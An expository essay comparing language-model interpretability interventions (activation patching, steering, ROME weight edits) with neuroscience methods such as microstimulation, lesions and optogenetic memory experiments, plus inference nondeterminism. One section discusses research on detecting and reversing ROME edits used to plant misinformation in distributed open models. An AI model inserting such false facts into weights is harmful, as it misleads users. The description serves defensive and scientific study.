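The structural causal model describes a network as exact mathematics, but the computer that runs the network has to round its numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a simple example. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A transformer computes each activation from long sums of products, so adding the products in a different order can change the activation slightly.

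Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order changes mainly because the batch size varies. A server processes several users' requests together and divides up the sums differently depending on how many there are, so the answer to one request depends on how busy the server is. A common explanation is that graphics processors do many calculations in parallel and the timing varies. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this explanation, which the lab quotes and disputes. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave identical results every time.

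Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at a setting where the model always picks the most probable token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

A tiny difference can have this effect when two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run. In another run, "have" was more probable, at 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent for "know". They ran several models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one 7-billion-weight reasoning model using 16-bit numbers, accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage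 points across these settings. On a larger set of math problems, it was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on the competition problems disappeared.

Thinking Machines Lab's fix keeps the order of addition the same at every batch size. When attention sums over 1,000 tokens, for example, the program always divides the sum into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, instead of using whatever division would keep the processor busiest. With this fix, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, it raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the approach the same month.

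The fix does not yet work everywhere. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and another such program, vLLM. With a Llama model, vLLM's mode gave identical results in every comparison. With a Gemma model and one common version of attention, results matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, and in just 5 of 384 comparisons between text the model generated token by token and the same text processed all at once. Because of this last mismatch, an interpretability researcher who feeds a finished answer back through the model may not record exactly the activations that produced it. Qin and colleagues built their own program, Vosti, which matched in every test.

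Researchers who run a model themselves can avoid most variation between runs by keeping the conditions constant. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got bit-identical results with ordinary software by fixing the type of processor, the software versions, the number format, the way the model was split across processors, and the batch size. The content of other requests in the batch never affected the results. The only real randomness came from certain routines for models with weights compressed to integers. But major updates to the software libraries changed the hidden states by 1 to 5 percent. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each be perfectly repeatable and still disagree, so an exact measurement of an effect applies to one particular setup.

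The two runs of a pair need the same setup too, including the batch size. Patching an activation with its own value is an easy check, because any change in the output must then come from rounding. Rounding errors are not always negligible compared with the effects researchers study. The probability of "know" differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs above, while the average effect of restoring attention at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL peaked at 1.6 points. Such errors should mostly cancel in an average over 1,000 prompts, but they could matter for a claim about a single fact.

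### Models that outsiders cannot open

None of this helps an outsider studying a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. The outsider can send prompts and read the answers, but can't record or replace activations. Repeating a prompt is not a controlled comparison either, because the outsider can't see how busy the server is or be sure that the weights are still the same. Newsome and colleagues had more access than this, since they could choose where to put an electrode.

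Outsiders can study open models instead, but the findings may not carry over. Choe and colleagues found early attention effects in Qwen models, but mostly not in GPT and LLaMA models.

### From one prompt to a general claim

Measuring the exact effect on a prompt about the Space Needle doesn't determine the effect on one about the Eiffel Tower. To generalize across facts, researchers have to sample prompts, which introduces ordinary statistical uncertainty. Asiaee bounds this uncertainty with a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality. For a score between 0 and 1 and n independently drawn prompts, the sample average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 prompts and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points. This guarantee holds only if researchers fix the number of prompts in advance. If they keep checking and stop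 when the result looks good, they need a different method. They also need a correction if they pick the best-scoring of many components.

The average applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Meng and colleagues used prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, so their figures cover facts that the model already gets right.

The choice of interventions also affects how faithful a simplified model appears. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, by swapping some of its internal values for those from another image and checking whether the simplified version still gave the same answer as the original. When each value had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, the best version agreed 99 percent of the time. At 50 percent, it agreed only 69 percent of the time. Both figures are correct, but it is reasonable to call this version faithful to the original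 only under the first condition.

Different metrics can give very different results for the same runs. Suppose one patch raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 1 percent, and another raises it from 50 to 50.9 percent. Both increase the probability by 0.9 percentage points, but the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by about 2.3 in the first case and by less than 0.04 in the second. Ranking components by log-odds may therefore produce quite a different list from ranking them by probability.

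These findings may also apply to only one network. Training usually starts from random weights, and a different random seed produces a different network, like another animal of the same species. Laboratories can all study the same model, but a hundred papers about GPT-2 XL are still about one individual, whereas Newsome and Pare used a second monkey. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithm a network uses can stay fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes even when the components that carry it out change. If so, "the model looks up the subject first" is more likely to generalize than "the model does this around layer 17". Weight edits are supposed to support the second kind of claim.

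### What an activation means

A complete record of activations and weights still has to be interpreted. *Visualizing Weights* compares the task to reverse engineering a large compiled program, with the weights as its machine instructions.

Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from a model's activations. As Hu and colleagues note, a probe can succeed even if the model never uses that information. Language models encode some grammatical properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on, and a probe's accuracy on a property is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize what they see.

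Suppose a probe decodes "Seattle" from the model's state at "le", the last token of "Space Needle". The model may still get its answer from somewhere else. To test this, a researcher can repeat the run with the information the probe decoded removed and the rest of the state unchanged, then check whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was probably using that information, or something removed along with it. If it doesn't, the model may not have used the information, or it may have had another way to reach the answer.

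## Changing weights compared with stimulating tissue

When Newsome and colleagues passed a current into area MT, it biased the monkey's judgment on the trials in which it flowed. A ROME edit changes a weight matrix once, and the model uses the changed matrix in every later run, although the effect is large only when the prompt produces something similar to the edit's key. The current therefore changes activity, while the edit changes how the network turns one pattern of activity into the next. The equivalent experiment would be a single operation on MT that permanently made one particular pattern of dots look like leftward motion and left the rest of the monkey's vision normal.

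Optogenetics and activation patching are better matched, because both change activity. The mismatch arises only when someone extends the comparison to weights.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Steering is a closer counterpart to stimulation. A researcher adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a version meant to make a model more truthful. The researchers give the model questions followed by true or false answers and record the outputs of its attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. For each of 16 heads selected from 1,024, they subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true ones. They then multiply this difference by a chosen strength and add it to the head's output at every token the model writes.

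The added vector is the same whatever the question. Stimulation in MT was similar, because the current at a given site favored the same direction whether the dots moved left, right or at random. If the researchers stop adding the vector, the next run is normal.

### How a rank-one edit changes activations

A weight edit can only affect a model's answer by changing activations, and for a rank-one edit the change has a simple form. Let W be a layer's output matrix, o the vector that enters it, and r the residual stream before the layer adds its contribution. (In an MLP layer, o is the key.) The layer normally produces r + Wo. A rank-one edit adds the matrix baᵀ to W, where b is a column vector and aᵀ a row vector, so the layer now produces

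- r + (W + baᵀ)o = r + Wo + b(aᵀo)

The product aᵀo is a single number, the dot product a·o. Therefore

- edited output = original output + (a·o)b

Steering with a constant vector c gives

- steered output = original output + c

Steering and rank-one weight edits both add a vector to the residual stream. In steering, the researcher fixes the vector's size in advance, while in a rank-one edit the size depends on the input. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* derives this for the output matrices of attention layers, but the algebra is the same for an MLP layer. In ROME, the added vector is a multiple of Λ, and the multiple is the dot product of C⁻¹k\* with the input to the edited matrix.

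The earlier two-dimensional example had a = (4/3, −2/3) and b = (−3/4, 3/4). Compare that edit with a constant vector (−1, 1) on two inputs:

| Input o | a·o | The edit adds | The constant vector adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the key | 4/3 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (0.5, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

The two interventions have the same effect on the key. On the other input, the edit does nothing, while the constant vector adds the same push as before. But the edit has no threshold. An input of (2, 0) gets twice the push that the key gets, and for (0, 1) the dot product is −2/3, so the edit adds (0.5, −0.5), which points in the opposite direction. Saying that an edit acts on inputs that "resemble the key" is shorthand for saying that their dot product with a is large.

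On the prompt about the Space Needle, a weight edit and a vector added at "le" give the later layers the same numbers, provided the edit has no appreciable effect at the other tokens. Someone would have to test other prompts to tell the two apart.

ROME's search for v\* is a kind of steering, because the weights stay fixed. The difference between v\* and the layer's usual output, v\* − Wk\*, is a steering vector that works for the Space Needle prompt. So before any weight is changed, the search shows that the later layers will produce "Paris" if layer 18 supplies the right vector. Editing the weight matrix then makes the steering permanent and selective.

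An intervention can have either of those properties without the other. GPT-2 XL's MLP layers also have a bias, a fixed vector that each layer adds to its output, and a researcher who added c to the bias would steer the model permanently on every input. A researcher could also compute (a·o)b during a single run and add it without changing the weights.

### Weakening and restoring a memory in rats

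Neuroscientists can also make lasting changes to synapses, the connections between neurons, and these experiments are closer counterparts of a weight edit than microstimulation is. In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) turned a memory off with long-term depression (LTD), a lasting decrease in the strength of synapses, and back on with long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase.

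The team used a virus to make neurons in the auditory regions of rats sensitive to light. They placed an optical fiber above the lateral amygdala, a region essential for learning to fear a cue, where some of these neurons' axons end. Instead of a tone, the cue was light delivered directly to the axons at 10 pulses per second. After the team paired the light with foot shocks, the light alone made the rats press a lever for a reward less often, which was the measure of fear. In brain slices from these rats, a standard marker of synaptic strength averaged 4.4, compared with 2.1 in rats that received light and shocks at unrelated times.

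The team delivered 900 pulses at one per second to weaken the synapses. A day later, the 12 rats no longer reacted to the cue. Five bursts of 100 pulses, at 100 per second, brought the fear back, and a second round of both treatments gave the same results. In separate recordings from anesthetized rats, the slow pulses reduced the amygdala's response to a test flash to 82 percent of its earlier size. The fast bursts increased it to 118 percent.

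The same fast bursts produced no fear in rats that had not yet learned to fear the cue. Strengthening these synapses therefore isn't enough to create the memory, and in the trained rats some effect of the training must have survived the weakening. Nabavi and colleagues suggest that fear may depend on strengthening only some of the inputs, perhaps those to neurons that also respond to the shock, or that pairing the cue with the shock may cause further changes that the bursts do not.

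ROME, by contrast, needs no earlier trace. It can make a model output that the Space Needle is in Paris, even though the model never learned this. The bursts worked only in rats that had been through the pairing, so their success, unlike that of a ROME edit, is evidence of an earlier memory.

A weaker interpretation of the rat experiment is also possible. The cue and the treatment used the same axons, so the slow pulses may have made the cue too weak to retrieve a memory stored elsewhere. The team also weakened the synapses of rats that had just learned to fear a real tone, which reduced that fear. But the tone probably reaches the amygdala through many of the same axons, so this result doesn't show which interpretation is right.

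The effect of weakening synapses also depends on timing. In *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* (2021), weakening synapses 30 minutes or 24 hours after training impaired the memory, but weakening them after about 5 minutes had no significant effect. Weakening the same synapses again the next day impaired the memory in control animals but not in the animals treated early. This suggests that the early treatment led the brain to form the memory with other synapses. A language model whose weights stay fixed after an edit can't relearn the fact using other weights.

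### Shrinking recently enlarged spines

The slow pulses affected every light-sensitive synapse within reach. In *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*, Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues (2015) instead targeted synapses that had recently grown stronger. Most excitatory synapses lie on dendritic spines, small protrusions from a neuron that are generally larger where the connection is stronger. The team built a protein that collects in recently strengthened spines and makes them shrink under blue light.

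The University of Tokyo's *Labeling and erasing synaptic memory traces in the brain* describes the main test. Mice practiced a motor task, which enlarged some spines in the motor cortex and created new ones. Shining light on the motor cortex then reversed these changes, and the mice lost the improvement from practice. When the team instead shrank spines that a different motor task had enlarged in the same region, the original skill survived. This control rules out general harm from the light or from shrinking spines as the cause of the loss. A lesion could not have separated the two tasks, because it would have destroyed the synapses involved in both.

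According to UNC School of Medicine's *Erasing memories of mice with a beam of light*, the labeled spines were concentrated in 10 to 20 percent of neurons, with about 100 in each. Of these results, this experiment best supports the view that learned changes in particular connections matter, because the light acted on spines and left the cells in place. But it shows only that the mice needed those connections to perform the skill. The light also erased something learned, whereas ROME writes something new.

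### Recall without strengthened synapses

Experiments on amnesia suggest that a memory can outlast the strengthening of its synapses. These experiments use engram cells, neurons that were active when an animal formed a memory and that help the animal recall it. Experimenters can make these cells produce a light-sensitive protein, then activate them later with light.

In 2015, experimenters gave mice foot shocks in a chamber, then immediately injected some of them with anisomycin. This drug blocks protein production and so disrupts consolidation, the process that stabilizes a new memory. The treated mice froze much less than untreated ones when they returned to the chamber the next day. Their engram cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, also lacked the stronger synapses and denser spines found in untreated mice.

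But when light activated those cells in a different chamber, both groups froze to the same extent. A day later, the treated mice still showed amnesia in the original chamber. Light did not produce this freezing in mice that had never received shocks, or in mice whose memory the experimenters had prevented from forming by interfering with another part of the hippocampus during training. *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* uses the term "silent engram" for a memory that light can retrieve but natural cues can't.

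A stimulated cell can make a mouse freeze only through its connections to other cells, so the experiment doesn't show that cells store the memory independently of their connections. The experimenters found that engram cells in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to engram cells in the next area, CA3, than to other cells there, and that the drug did not change this. They proposed that the memory may lie in the pattern of connections, while stronger synapses help ordinary cues reach the right cells. On this view, the disagreement is about whether the pattern of connections or their strength matters. That distinction hardly applies to an MLP layer, where every neuron connects to every component of the residual stream and a missing connection is a weight of zero.

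Causal tracing is a closer parallel to the experiment. Light activates the engram cells directly, bypassing the weak synapses that should have activated them, so successful recall is evidence of what those cells can trigger, not of how a cue normally reaches them. Restoring a clean state at "le" likewise bypasses all the weights that normally produce it, so the model would still answer "Seattle" if some of those weights were damaged.

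ROME directly calculates the weight change that inserts a false fact, whereas inserting a false memory in a mouse relied on the mouse's own learning to change its synapses. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind, which might seem the closest parallel to inserting a false fact. Experimenters used light to activate cells that belonged to the memory of one place while the mouse received a shock, and the mouse came to fear that place. The light supplied only activity, and no one specified where the learning would change synapses or by how much.

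### Synapse-level tools in 2026

Most of this research still works with whole cells. *Distinct spatial distribution of potentiated dendritic spines* (2026) notes that most methods identify cells by genes that switch on briefly when a neuron is active. The study itself maps strengthened spines in hippocampal neurons that were active while animals formed or recalled a memory. The October 2026 review *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders* describes memory research in terms of labeling and stimulating groups of neurons.

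Methods for changing synapses are also less selective than their names suggest. Another 2026 review, *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, warns that using light to strengthen the synapses of engram cells also changes the excitability and synaptic transmission of other neurons in the region, so any improvement in memory may come partly from those neurons. The direction of an effect can also depend on the preparation. The light-sensitive protein that shrank spines in the mouse experiment is a modified form of Rac1, but briefly activating Rac1 with light made spines grow in hippocampal slices from rat pups.

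To calculate a synaptic edit, an experimenter would also need to know the existing synaptic strengths. In *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) review complete wiring diagrams of nervous systems, which now include the whole central nervous system of the adult fruit fly. These diagrams show one animal at one moment, and the number of synapses between two neurons does not directly indicate how strongly they affect each other. The review mentions rewiring circuits in living animals only as something that emerging technologies may allow.

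### What exact undo makes possible

With the original matrix saved, a researcher can switch the answer from Seattle to Paris and back as often as necessary. (Subtracting the edit from the new matrix is slightly less safe than restoring the saved one, because rounding may leave small differences.)

The rat experiment also had an off-and-on design, but the fast bursts did not return each synapse to its previous strength. The same 12 rats went through every stage in the same order, so each treatment acted on synapses that earlier ones had altered. Testing can also change the memory, because every test presents the cue without a shock. Nabavi and colleagues showed that enough of these presentations alone remove the fear, and that fast bursts do not restore fear lost this way. A language model doesn't learn from test prompts unless someone trains it on them.

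Exact undo also allows every edit to start from the same network. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 successful edits for each of 31 relations, such as a person's profession or an organization's headquarters. Each of the 3,100 altered networks has a single changed fact and no traces of other edits. Researchers could not make that many changes from an identical starting point in any group of animals.

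Switching between the original and edited matrices shows that the weight change caused the change in the answer, but not that the original weights stored "Seattle".

### Reversing an edit without the original weights

Youssef and colleagues wanted to help people who have only the edited model. Someone could use ROME to plant misinformation in an open model and then distribute that model to users, who would not have the original weight matrix or know which fact had changed.

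Their method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered from largest to smallest:

- W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term works like the edit described above, adding the vector u to the output in proportion to how well the input matches v, scaled by σ. If an edit is unusually strong, it should appear among the first few terms. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the first term had the same direction as the edit. The similarity was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL and 0.77 in GPT-J, but only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit seems to be spread over several terms.

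To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues delete the largest terms and keep the rest. They tested this on 310 edits per model and checked whether the next token matched the original model's prediction:

| Model | Original prediction restored after deleting one term | Best result | Terms deleted for best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 |
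| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 31.9% | 62.9% | 10 |

In one example, an edit had made GPT-2 XL place the Hellenic Army's headquarters in Glasgow, and deleting 11 terms restored the original answer, Athens. But Qwen2.5 still said Nissan made the BMW 5 Series after 13 deletions. The method removes edits more reliably than it restores answers. With 15 terms deleted, Llama 3 gave the edited answer in only 6.5 percent of cases, but in about 13 percent it gave neither the edited answer nor the original. The best results slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a user without the original model couldn't tell how many deletions worked best. For the two GPT models, though, the exact number hardly matters beyond about ten.

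Deleting these terms also removes parts of the original matrix, but this seems to do little harm. On six standard language tasks, Llama 3 models did about as well after reversal as before it. (The comparison was with the edited models, not with the original one.)

The recovery of "Athens" shows that the edit did not erase whatever the network used to produce that answer. This also follows from the formula, which adds a term to W, so the original W is still part of the sum. An edit is therefore more like covering up an answer than replacing a stored record. This matrix may never have contained "Athens", in which case the rest of the network supplies it once the edit stops interfering.

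Deleting terms can also help detect an edit. Youssef and colleagues gave models 100 random Wikipedia passages and counted how many different continuations each passage produced as they deleted 0 to 15 terms. GPT-J averaged 1.37 continuations with its original weights and 2.46 after an edit. For Llama 3, the figures were 1.36 and 1.84.

Researchers could also recover an edit's new answer from the edited weights without knowing the question. They took 600 edited matrices and trained other weights in the model to output each edit's new answer when the only input was five meaningless tokens. On new edits, this method gave the right answer 99.4 percent of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91.2 percent for Qwen2.5. Accuracy stayed above 87 percent for relation types absent from the training set.

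Youssef and colleagues attribute this mainly to overfitting, meaning that an edit makes its new object far too probable. They also suggest that edited facts are more prominent in the weights than other facts. If so, ROME does not store "Paris" the way training stored "Seattle", and an edit is a poor model of how the network learned facts during training.

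## How far an intervention spreads beyond its target

An experimenter who stimulates or destroys a piece of brain tissue usually wants to learn about that piece alone, so the conclusion is unreliable if the intervention also affected other tissue. This happens easily in the brain, where a neuron's cell body is only one or two hundredths of a millimeter wide but its axon may run for centimeters, past cells with quite different functions.

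### Electrical current and distant cells

Early researchers pictured the activated neurons as a ball centered on the electrode tip, with stronger currents producing a larger ball. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* cites an early estimate that a single pulse of 40 microamperes directly excites cell bodies up to 400 micrometers away. Newsome and colleagues' figure of 85 micrometers for area MT also describes a compact region. Such figures were hard to check because the current interferes with the electrical recordings that might show which cells fired.

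In *Direct activation of sparse, distributed populations of cortical neurons by electrical microstimulation*, Histed, Bonin and Reid (2009) tracked calcium under a microscope to see which neurons the electrode activated. Even at the lowest currents, the active cells were scattered, some millimeters from the electrode. More current activated more cells within the same wide region rather than enlarging a ball of active cells around the electrode.

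The team suspected that the current was acting on axons near the electrode tip, whose cell bodies could be almost anywhere. To test this, they moved the tip 10 micrometers, less than the width of one cell. If the current had been exciting nearby cell bodies, mostly the same ones should have responded. According to Harvard Medical School's *Scientists Get First Close Look at Stimulated Brain*, the same number of neurons responded, but they were entirely different ones. Histed compares the tissue to a box of unwound yo-yos, in which a pencil tip touches a few strings that lead to disks all over the box.

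*Stoney vs Histed* (Kumaravelu, Sombeck and colleagues, 2022) uses a computer model of a column of cortex to reconcile the two accounts. In the model, the region where the current triggers impulses grows as the current increases, which fits the older work. The region containing the activated cell bodies stays about the same size, but more of the cells within it fire, as Histed and colleagues saw. How far the current reaches therefore depends on whether you measure where impulses start or which cells fire.

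The impulses then cross synapses and make other neurons fire. This happens especially when pulses come in rapid trains, as they did in the MT experiments, because their effects add up. But the effects of even a single pulse spread widely. Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023), in *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, stimulated the motor cortex of three macaques through one electrode at a time, at 5 to 50 microamperes. Neurons fired across the whole electrode array up to 12 milliseconds after the pulse, typically followed by inhibition lasting up to 150 milliseconds.

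The MT result still holds despite this. When stimulation had an effect, it almost always pushed the monkey's judgments toward the direction preferred by the neurons at the electrode tip, which activating a random scatter of cells would be unlikely to do. Perhaps most of the axons near the tip connected cells with similar preferences. But the experiment can't show that the cells within 85 micrometers produced the effect on their own.

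The same uncertainty matters for implants that restore a sense of touch by stimulating the cortex. *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination* notes that it is still unclear how far apart two stimulation sites must be to feel different, because nearby sites may activate overlapping groups of cells.

### Lesions that cut passing fibers

Removing brain tissue by suction also cuts axons that pass through it. Klink, Aubry and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* that many lesion researchers know to control for this damage. Even so, it misled the field for decades about the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes.

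People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex tend to be impulsive and have trouble regulating their emotions. They also do badly at reversal learning, in which the reward moves from one choice to another. Monkeys had similar problems after surgeons removed the region by suction. The standard conclusion was that the region inhibits emotional reactions and outdated habits.

In 2013, Rudebeck and colleagues compared suction with toxin injections, which spare those axons. Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, who continued this work, describe the design. Both kinds of lesion targeted the same three areas, numbered 11, 13 and 14 on the standard map, within the same boundaries and to a similar extent. The training procedures and the apparatus were also the same. The monkeys did three tasks:

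- reversal learning with objects
- reaching for food in the presence of a fake snake, which monkeys normally fear
- choosing between foods after eating their fill of one of them, which normally makes that food less attractive

Suction impaired performance on all three tasks. The toxin impaired only the third, about as much as suction did. So the region's own neurons are necessary for updating the value of a food, while the other two deficits apparently came from cut fibers. As Bell and Bultitude recount, Rudebeck and colleagues then used suction on only a small part of the region, chosen to cut the fibers. These monkeys had deficits in reversal learning and emotion similar to those after complete removal.

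Eldridge and colleagues looked for the fibers. They removed the orbitofrontal cortex on one side in three macaques and stained the brains for an enzyme found where axons release acetylcholine, a signaling chemical. In the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a neighboring region, there was less of the enzyme on the damaged side than on the intact side. There was no difference in the striatum, which gets most of its acetylcholine from its own cells. The surgery had therefore probably cut axons on their way to the cingulate. Whether this loss causes the deficits is still open, because the study didn't test behavior. (Monkeys rarely show lasting effects when only one side is damaged.)

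The 2013 experiment with toxins showed that the deficits after suction were poor evidence for the old theory. It didn't show where reversal learning takes place, and the orbitofrontal cortex may still play a part. *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* notes that many studies of rodents and New World monkeys find deficits, usually temporary, after lesions that spare fibers. *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* reports that silencing the region in macaques, with a drug that acts only on genetically altered cells, showed that it helps update the value of items whose rewards have changed. In *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function*, nine macaques that learned reversals showed prominent changes in gray matter at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex and in the adjoining insula, as well as in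 three other frontal regions.

Research on recognition memory underwent a similar correction. Researchers first attributed this kind of memory to the amygdala and hippocampus because monkeys recognized objects poorly after surgeons removed both structures by suction. But to reach them, the surgeons had to damage the adjacent cortex. Bell and Bultitude report that lesions of that cortex alone produced a similar deficit, while toxin lesions of the amygdala and hippocampus that spared the cortex and nearby fibers produced none.

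It is hard to tell how far a toxin has spread. Even a lesion made with electrodes can be much wider than the gap between them. Bray, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning*, passed 150 microamperes for one minute between electrodes 400 micrometers apart in a pig's cortex. The damage was 3.5 millimeters wide at the surface, almost nine times the gap, and about 2 millimeters deep. Some neurons inside the damaged region still looked normal. Experimenters can choose the location of these lesions precisely, but the exact extent varies from one lesion to the next.

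### Exact boundaries in a transformer

A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changes only one matrix, in layer 18, and anyone with the original model can find every changed weight by subtracting the original matrix from the edited one. The matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or 10.24 million weights, about 0.7 percent of the network. The edit changes nearly all of them because it adds the product of a column and a row, which generally has hardly any zeros.

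Researchers can also easily disable an MLP layer in a transformer without disrupting signals from earlier layers. The residual stream after the MLP layer is x″ = x′ + MLP(x′). If a researcher sets MLP(x′) to zero, x″ equals x′, so later layers still receive everything that earlier layers wrote. An ideal toxin lesion would do the same, stopping the local computation without harming passing signals. Setting all of x″ to zero would be more like suction, because it would also erase what earlier layers had written at that token.

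Activation patching can likewise confuse what a layer computes with what passes through it from earlier layers. Restoring the whole residual stream at one layer restores everything written there up to that point. The large effect that Meng and colleagues found at layer 15 therefore wasn't specific to that layer, and they had to restore the MLP outputs separately to isolate the contribution of the MLP layers. Neuroscientists needed a different kind of lesion to separate the two, but in a transformer researchers only need to choose which vector to overwrite.

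### Overlap among keys

An edit can still spread because an MLP layer applies the same matrix to every token of every text. A change made for the Space Needle is also present when the model processes text about the Eiffel Tower, and its effect there depends on the keys for the two landmarks.

The edit derived earlier adds Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ to W. For any other key k, the layer's output therefore changes by

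- (Ŵ − W)k = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk

Since C is symmetric, (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is the same as k\*ᵀC⁻¹. Substituting the formula for Λ gives

- change at k = (v\* − Wk\*) × s(k), where s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The edit changes the output for the edited key k\* by v\* − Wk\*. It changes the output for any key k by s(k) times that vector, and s(k\*) = 1.

In the earlier example, C has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and k\* = (1, 0), so C⁻¹k\* = (4/3, −2/3) and the denominator is 4/3. For a second key, k = (0.6, 0.8), the numerator is (4/3)(0.6) − (2/3)(0.8) = 4/15. Dividing by 4/3 gives 0.2, so this key receives 20 percent of the change. The full change was (−1, 1), so the layer's output for k moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.4, 1.0).

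If C were the identity matrix, the share would be the ordinary dot product of the two keys, 0.6. Taking account of how keys usually vary thus cuts the spread to this key from 60 to 20 percent. But the same correction makes things worse for other keys:

| Key | Share with C as given | Share if C were the identity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 100% | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 20% | 60% |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 100% | 60% |

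C describes keys whose two components tend to be large together and have the same sign. The formula protects keys like (0.6, 0.8) at the expense of unusual ones like (0.6, −0.8). The second key receives the entire change even though it is no closer to k\* than the first. If C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, the average squared share of the change that those keys receive is 0.75, compared with 1 if the researcher had used the identity in place of C. The formula therefore reduces the spread on average, but an edit may still strongly affect a particular subject.

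The mismatched keys in ROME's released code could wreck a whole model because they sometimes brought the formula's denominator close to zero, which made the shares enormous for almost every key.

The value of s(k) does not depend on the new answer. A researcher can therefore run the model on a million words of text, record the keys, and rank every token by how strongly an edit to the Space Needle would affect it before choosing Paris or changing the model. The comparable list for a brain, made before the current was switched on, would name every neuron the current would activate.

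### What one layer's arithmetic leaves out

For a single edit, the formula gives the exact change in the layer's output, up to rounding. The keys at layer 18 come from lower layers, which the edit doesn't change, so the same text produces the same keys as before. The keys change once the edited model writes a different word, because the text differs from that point on. They also change if the researcher has edited a lower layer.

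The formula doesn't give the change in the model's answer. If a building in Seattle receives 20 percent of the edit's change, the probability of "Seattle" won't necessarily fall by 20 percent. It may barely change if the model was confident, or the model may switch to another answer that was nearly as likely. Small changes at many tokens can also combine when attention gathers information from them.

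s(k) measures how much of the change a key receives, not whether the change is desirable. The model computes the key at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", before it reads the rest of the sentence, so "The Space Needle is in", "The Space Needle was designed by" and "The Space Needle opened in" all produce the same key and receive the full change. The edit therefore spreads most to other facts about the same building. ROME's only explicit protection for these facts is a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", and its objective has no term for the building's architect or the year it opened.

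An edit can also fail to change facts that should change with it, because it spreads according to the similarity of keys, not logical consequence. If the Space Needle were in Paris, Seattle would have lost a landmark, but a question about Seattle's landmarks has a different subject and therefore a different key. If that key receives only a small share of the edit, the model will go on answering as before. This is probably why the reversed sentence about Seattle's iconic landmark needs its own edit, a limitation that Meng and colleagues acknowledge.

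### Side effects of a single edit

In their prompts about nearby subjects, such as other places in Seattle, Meng and colleagues counted how often the right answer stayed ahead of the edit's new one. They also measured the average gap between the two probabilities. The comparison methods were ordinary training on the new statement (fine-tuning) and the same training with a limit on how far the weights could move. For GPT-2 XL, the results were:

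| Method | New answer preferred on paraphrases | Right answer preferred for nearby subjects | Average gap for nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.7% | 78.1% | 5.0 points |
| ROME | 96.4% | 75.4% | 4.2 points |
| Fine-tuning | 87.9% | 40.4% | −6.2 points |
| Limited fine-tuning | 48.7% | 70.3% | 3.5 points |

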